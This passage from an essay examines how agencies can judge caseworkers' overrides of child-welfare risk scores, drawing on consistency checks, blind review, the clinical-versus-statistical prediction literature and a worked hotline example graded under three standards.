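An agency can find some mistakes without an answer key by giving workers the same case twice. Suppose a worker decides 100 old files, then sees them again months later without being told, and decides 20 of them differently. If each file has one right decision, at least one of the two decisions was wrong in each of those 20 files. That makes at least 20 mistakes in 200 decisions, or 10%.

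The true error rate could be far higher. A worker who dismisses every report from a grandparent will look perfectly consistent.

An agency can also test a worker's stated reason by checking whether the worker applies it consistently. Suppose a worker says they overrode a high score because the caller was in a custody dispute with the parent, but the agency finds that the worker overrode 12 of 40 high-scoring reports from such callers. Either something else distinguished those 12, in which case the reason was incomplete, or the custody dispute did not drive the decision. To find out, a trainer could give workers pairs of files that differ only in who called. Pairs that differ only in the family's race would test whether race affects decisions, which nobody would record as a reason.

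In a blind second review, another person reads the file and listens to the call without knowing what the first worker decided or what happened to the family. A reviewer who knew the decision could defer to the colleague who made it, and knowing the outcome could make a reasonable decision look foolish. The agency should mix overrides with cases in which the worker followed the tool, so that reviewers can't guess which kind they are reviewing.

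Reviewers could also help show whether the call contained something the tool lacked. Suppose the agency takes 100 cases in which a worker declined to investigate despite a high score, and gives each to two reviewers. One hears the call and the other sees only the file. If the reviewers who heard the call decline 70 cases and the others decline 40, information in the call probably explains much of the support for the overrides. If both groups decline 70, whatever persuaded them was probably in the file, and the tool's score may already reflect it.

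If blind reviewers support a worker's overrides no more often than they would support randomly chosen ones, the worker has a problem that can be discovered without waiting two years. Agreement between workers doesn't prove they are right, though, just as it doesn't for radiologists.

*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) extends this kind of assessment from single decisions to the whole arrangement of person and tool. It treats their collaboration as a process that can be more or less reliable. Several kinds of evidence can support its reliability, including a record of the two doing better together than either does alone. The paper also recommends that organisations report on whether the task is valid, whether performance holds up after updates, who governs the system and how people learn to use it competently. A hotline could repeat its planted-error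 test after every new version of the tool instead of waiting for outcomes. These signs would still be misleading if past success had been measured by a poor proxy.

### The case for following the rule

The most serious objection to grading reasons is that experts with good reasons often make worse predictions than simple rules. The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed early comparisons in a 1954 book and found that statistical rules usually matched or beat clinicians. Robyn Dawes later showed that even crude rules that weight every factor equally can predict well. In a 2000 meta-analysis, William Grove and colleagues found that rules were about 10% more accurate on average. Rules were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%. A 2006 meta-analysis of 56 years of research, by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues,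 also favoured statistical methods.

Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did relatively worse when they had information from interviews. This is especially awkward for critical use, because a hotline call resembles an interview and is the main source of the information that a worker has and the tool lacks.

Meehl accepted that people should sometimes override a rule. In his best-known example, a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema, but the professor has just broken a leg. But Dawes, David Faust and Meehl wrote in 1989 that clinicians who are free to depart from a rule seem to find too many exceptions and make more wrong corrections than right ones.

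Suppose a worker overrides a tool in 100 cases and gives a plausible reason each time. In 20 of them the reason is as decisive as a broken leg, and the override is right. In the other 80 the reason makes no difference and the tool is right 70% of the time, so the worker is right in 24. The worker gets 44 cases right in total, but would have got 56 right by following the tool every time. A reviewer who graded only the reasons might approve all 100 overrides.

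Defenders of expert judgement can reply that all these comparisons need an agreed outcome that somebody observed in every case. Guerdan, Holstein and Wu (2022), in *Under-reliance or misalignment?*, accept that statistical predictions can outperform experts in many tasks, but argue that the available labels are often imperfect proxies for what experts care about. For example, a tool tends to score young defendants as high-risk because youth is associated with re-arrest, but judges sometimes release them anyway because they consider young people less to blame. If reliance is scored against re-arrests, these releases count as under-reliance, and a court that acted on that result might train judges to disregard a consideration they think justice requires.

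The reply is right about what the comparisons can prove, but accepting it without limits would be dangerous, because a judge who misjudged the risk could also claim to have been thinking about blame. If an unmeasured goal can excuse any override, no evidence could count against an override. Meehl's side can also object that a goal that matters shouldn't depend on each judge's memory and mood. If a court wants more leniency for defendants under 18, it can write that into the rule and apply it to all of them.

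Before anyone knows the results, an agency would have to agree which goals count and how to measure them. Workers would record their reason for each override, and blind reviewers would rate it. The agency would then let a randomly chosen half of the overrides stand and investigate the other half anyway. The table shows one possible result for families whom workers wanted to leave alone, with invented rates of serious injury to a child within a year.

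| Reviewers' rating of the reason | Override stands | Investigated anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 5% | 5% |
| Poor | 10% | 5% |

Here the well-reasoned overrides spared families an investigation without any extra injuries, while the poorly reasoned ones did harm. That would be strong evidence for grading overrides by their reasons. If the top row also showed 10% and 5%, the good reasons would only have made bad decisions look sound, unless the agency had agreed beforehand that sparing families an investigation was worth that many injuries.

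Such an experiment would be difficult. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 5% and 10%, it would need about 430 families in each of the four groups, or more than 1,700 overrides. It would also put some families through investigations that a worker thought unnecessary. This is easier to defend than investigating families at random, since the county's default already recommends these investigations, but many people would still object.

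Existing field studies, such as the experiment in *Better Together?*, compare decisions made with and without access to a score. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, used a technical constraint in a large American county's case-management system that happened to give workers access to a risk model in only some cases. Neither design compares overrides made for good reasons with those made for bad ones.

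### One phone call under three standards

Suppose a neighbour tells a hotline that a seven-year-old spends nights alone. The family's score is 19 out of 20, so the county investigates by default. The worker phones the child's grandmother, who explains that the child sleeps at her flat whenever the mother works nights. When asked again, the neighbour remembers seeing the mother and child leave together. The worker recommends no investigation and the supervisor agrees.

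Judging the override by its outcome means waiting two years. The override counts as right if no court removes the child in that time. But if a court removes the child after 20 months because the mother has developed an addiction, the override counts as under-reliance, even though no one could have discovered this on the phone that night.

A strategy-graded standard, such as that of Guo and colleagues, depends on how often the tool is right in similar disagreements. Suppose it is right in 65% of disagreements with such a high score, but in only 30% of those where a relative has accounted for the child. Overriding the tool was then the better choice, even if the child is later removed. But if the county doesn't record whether a relative accounted for the child, an analyst will see only the 65% and call the same decision under-reliance.

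A reviewer who grades the process would ask whether the worker knew that the score predicts removal, whether the grandmother's account was new information, and whether the worker would have believed another family's grandmother. If all three answers are yes, the override was sound, and the reviewer can say so the next morning.

The three standards come apart when the details change. The table assumes that the analyst has records of the calls.

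| What happened | By result | By expected accuracy | By process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmother accounts for the child, no removal | Right | Right | Sound |
| Grandmother accounts for the child, removal after 20 months | Under-reliance | Right | Sound |
| Mother merely sounds calm on the phone, no removal | Right | Under-reliance | Unsound |
| Grandmother accounts for the child, but such accounts are often false, no removal | Right | Under-reliance | Sound |

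In the third row, the worker was lucky. A calm voice is weak evidence of where a child sleeps, so the tool was still more likely to be right. The worker's choice counts as correct only under the outcome-graded standard.

The last row is an example of Meehl's objection. Suppose the county's records show that the tool is right in 65% of disagreements even when a relative vouches for the family. The worker had a sensible reason that would have persuaded most colleagues, but should still have followed the tool. If the county had told its staff about the 65% figure, a worker who ignored it would fail the process standard too, because weighing a relative's word includes knowing how often such assurances are false. If the county had withheld the figure, the county would be at fault, not the worker.
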